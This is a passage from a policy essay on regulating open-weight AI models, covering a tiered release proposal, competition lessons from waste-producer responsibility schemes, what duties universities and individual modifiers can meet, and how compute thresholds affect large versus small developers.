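*Beyond the Binary* proposes a middle option between publishing every model and publishing none. Its survey of the industry in mid-2025 found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights. Meta released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The French company Mistral had published rules for moderating what users type, but no plan for testing what its models could do.

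The sharpest contrast was between Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. That index does not measure help with weapons, so the scores don't show whether R1 carried the risk Anthropic warned about. But if it had, no shared rule would have kept its weights private.

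Under the proposal, a release would go through these steps:

1. Government safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology describe how people might misuse a model, then set tests and risk thresholds.
2. The developer tests its model before release and presents evidence that it is safe enough.
3. If the model stays below the thresholds, as most would, the developer may publish the weights.
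4. If it exceeds them but would clearly help science, only approved researchers get access. Some may download the weights, much as approved researchers can use medical records in the UK Biobank. Others work in a "sandbox", where they can experiment with the model without receiving the weights.
5. If no form of release is safe, the developer keeps the model to itself.

A model could move to a more open tier if better safeguards or ways of tracing copies became available. Governments would also set up teams to detect attacks that used AI, since some dangerous models would get out anyway.

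The fourth step is the weakest. One careless or dishonest researcher can leak a restricted model to the public, and Meta's first Llama model leaked despite such restrictions. A sandbox avoids this, but somebody has to pay to run it, and a hospital could not protect its patients' privacy by running the model on its own computers. Özcan acknowledges in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that adapting the rules for medical databases to AI would need careful new design.

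Tiers also fail to address the best-documented harm, sexual deepfakes. An image generator that cannot help anyone make a weapon would pass every test for catastrophic risk, so its developer could publish it in the most open tier even though people would use it to make deepfakes. The fund and complaint procedures that could help victims would still be necessary. But tiers could make the duties fit each model better, because a developer could owe more monitoring for a model close to a threshold than for one far below it.

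### What waste schemes did to competition

EPR shows how shared duties can affect a market. A country often has only one PRO for each kind of product. The reasons Dimitropoulos and colleagues give for this include lower costs, fewer free riders and easier supervision by a regulator. But a PRO without competitors has less reason to be efficient. Nobody has established when one PRO works better than several, because costs differ too much between products and countries.

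A PRO also brings competitors together. Members may exchange information about their sales, which can help them agree to pass the fee on to customers, divide up the market or make it harder for new firms to enter. One remedy is to have an independent company collect the data and give each member only what it needs. Dimitropoulos and colleagues cite Kaffine and O'Reilly's view that individual schemes may be more suitable for concentrated markets.

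The market for advanced AI models is concentrated. If the largest laboratories ran a shared body for testing models and collecting incident reports, they could write standards that suited their own methods, or learn from the reports what their rivals were about to release. An independent body could handle the reports and publish the results without revealing one developer's plans to another. The large laboratories can afford to do their own testing, so only smaller developers would need a shared testing service.

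EPR also raises prices and, in theory, reduces how much producers sell. Part of that reduction is intended, because fewer products mean less waste. But a developer that earns nothing from an open model cannot pass a $50,000 annual cost on to its users, so it may publish two models instead of five. The public would see no price increase, and nobody would know what the three unpublished models could have done.

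EPR covers imports as well as domestic products, so it should not favour foreign firms. With open weights, this holds only for developers that want to do business in the country. A Chinese laboratory that posts a model for free might ignore duties that an American or European one has to obey, and users can download either laboratory's model.

Small firms often get lighter duties. Britain's packaging scheme charges disposal fees only to businesses with a turnover of at least £2 million that supply more than 50 tonnes of packaging a year. Smaller ones, down to £1 million and 25 tonnes, only have to register and report, and those below that have no duties under the scheme. This division is sensible because the regulator still learns something from a small firm's report, while collecting its fee might cost more than the fee brings in. But somebody else then has to pay for the waste from the small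 firm's packaging.

### Who could meet each duty?

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that many regulatory frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. The same rule can still be easy for one developer to follow and impossible for another.

A professor might train a model with a three-year grant and four doctoral students. The group can document the model well, since it has to describe its methods to publish a paper. It can run standard tests, but probably needs outside help to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. Handling incident reports is harder, because by the fourth year the grant has ended and the students have other jobs, so a report may reach an inbox that nobody reads. Insurance against misuse may be unavailable, and if the university had to pay for harm that strangers caused with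 the model, its lawyers would almost certainly tell the professor not to release it.

An individual modifier has even less money but often a simpler task. Someone who fine-tunes a model to answer questions about gardening can name the parent model, describe the new data and check whether the derivative still refuses the original developer's list of harmful requests. This might take an afternoon. The modifier can also read complaints but cannot credibly promise to keep doing so for five years.

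| Duty | Large laboratory | University | Single modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can employ specialists to attack its own model | Can run standard tests; needs a shared laboratory for dangerous subjects | Can compare the derivative's refusals with the original's |
| Documentation | Has the information already | Has the information already | Can name the parent, the new data and the purpose |
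| Incident intake | Can staff a desk for years | Can manage until the grant ends, then needs a successor | Can answer messages, but may stop at any time |
| Insurance | Can buy some cover and set aside its own money | Depends on whether a grant can pay for it | Unrealistic |
| Payment for harm | Can pay large sums, though not for a catastrophe | Can pay limited damages if careless; might stop releasing under unlimited liability | Can rarely pay more than a small sum |

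All three can document their models, so exempting small developers from that duty saves them little. They differ most in their ability to buy insurance and pay for harm. A law that applied those two duties to everyone would collect little money from universities and hobbyists, and it might lead the careful ones to stop publishing while the careless ones ignored it.

### Would duties entrench the largest companies?

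Sacks, Buytaert and Mishcon de Reya all warn that restrictions could favour the largest AI companies. Fixed costs give them good reason. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent, and a full set of safety tests costs $1 million. The cost of the tests is the same for every model, but the cost of training is not:

| Model | Training compute | Cost of training | Tests compared with training |
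|---|---|---|---|
| Large general-purpose model | 10²⁵ FLOP | About $14 million | 7% |
| Small general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | About $140,000 | 7 times as much |
| Hospital's fine-tuned summariser | 10²¹ FLOP | About $1,400 | 700 times as much |

If the tests applied to every model, almost nobody except large companies would publish one. A threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP would exempt the two smaller models. The large model's costs would rise by 7%, but a company that can spend $14 million on training can probably afford another million. Amodei makes a similar argument, pointing to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

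The reply is convincing for testing, with two reservations. First, a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $14 million model will cost less than $2 million in six years, and a university might then train one. Regulators would have to raise the threshold or replace it with a test of what the model can do. Second, thresholds exempt developers whose models cause harm, including makers of image generators. Those developers could still face the cheaper duties, such as checking training images and answering complaints.

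Duties could also strengthen large firms in a way that thresholds do less to prevent. Small developers mostly build on models that large ones have published, most often Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights because of its duties, thousands of small firms that had no duties themselves would lose future versions of the model they depended on. They could keep using the old version or pay for access to a closed model.

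The risk that large developers stop releasing weights depends on which duties they get. A company that publishes weights to win customers is unlikely to stop because it has to keep a contact address, publish its test results and employ a few people to answer reports. It might well stop if it had to pay for every foreseeable catastrophe that any derivative caused in the next five years, as the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill proposes. That would be a good result for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. But the company might also withhold a model with no such ability, simply because nobody could estimate how much it might owe.

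Researchers could use New York's RAISE Act to look for such effects, because it applies only to large developers with high revenue. They could measure how much the rate at which these companies publish weights changes after the Act takes effect in January 2027, and compare that with the change among smaller companies. The comparison would be rough, since there are few large developers and China may restrict its own laboratories at about the same time. It would also cover only fairly light duties, since the Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents but does not make them pay for misuse.
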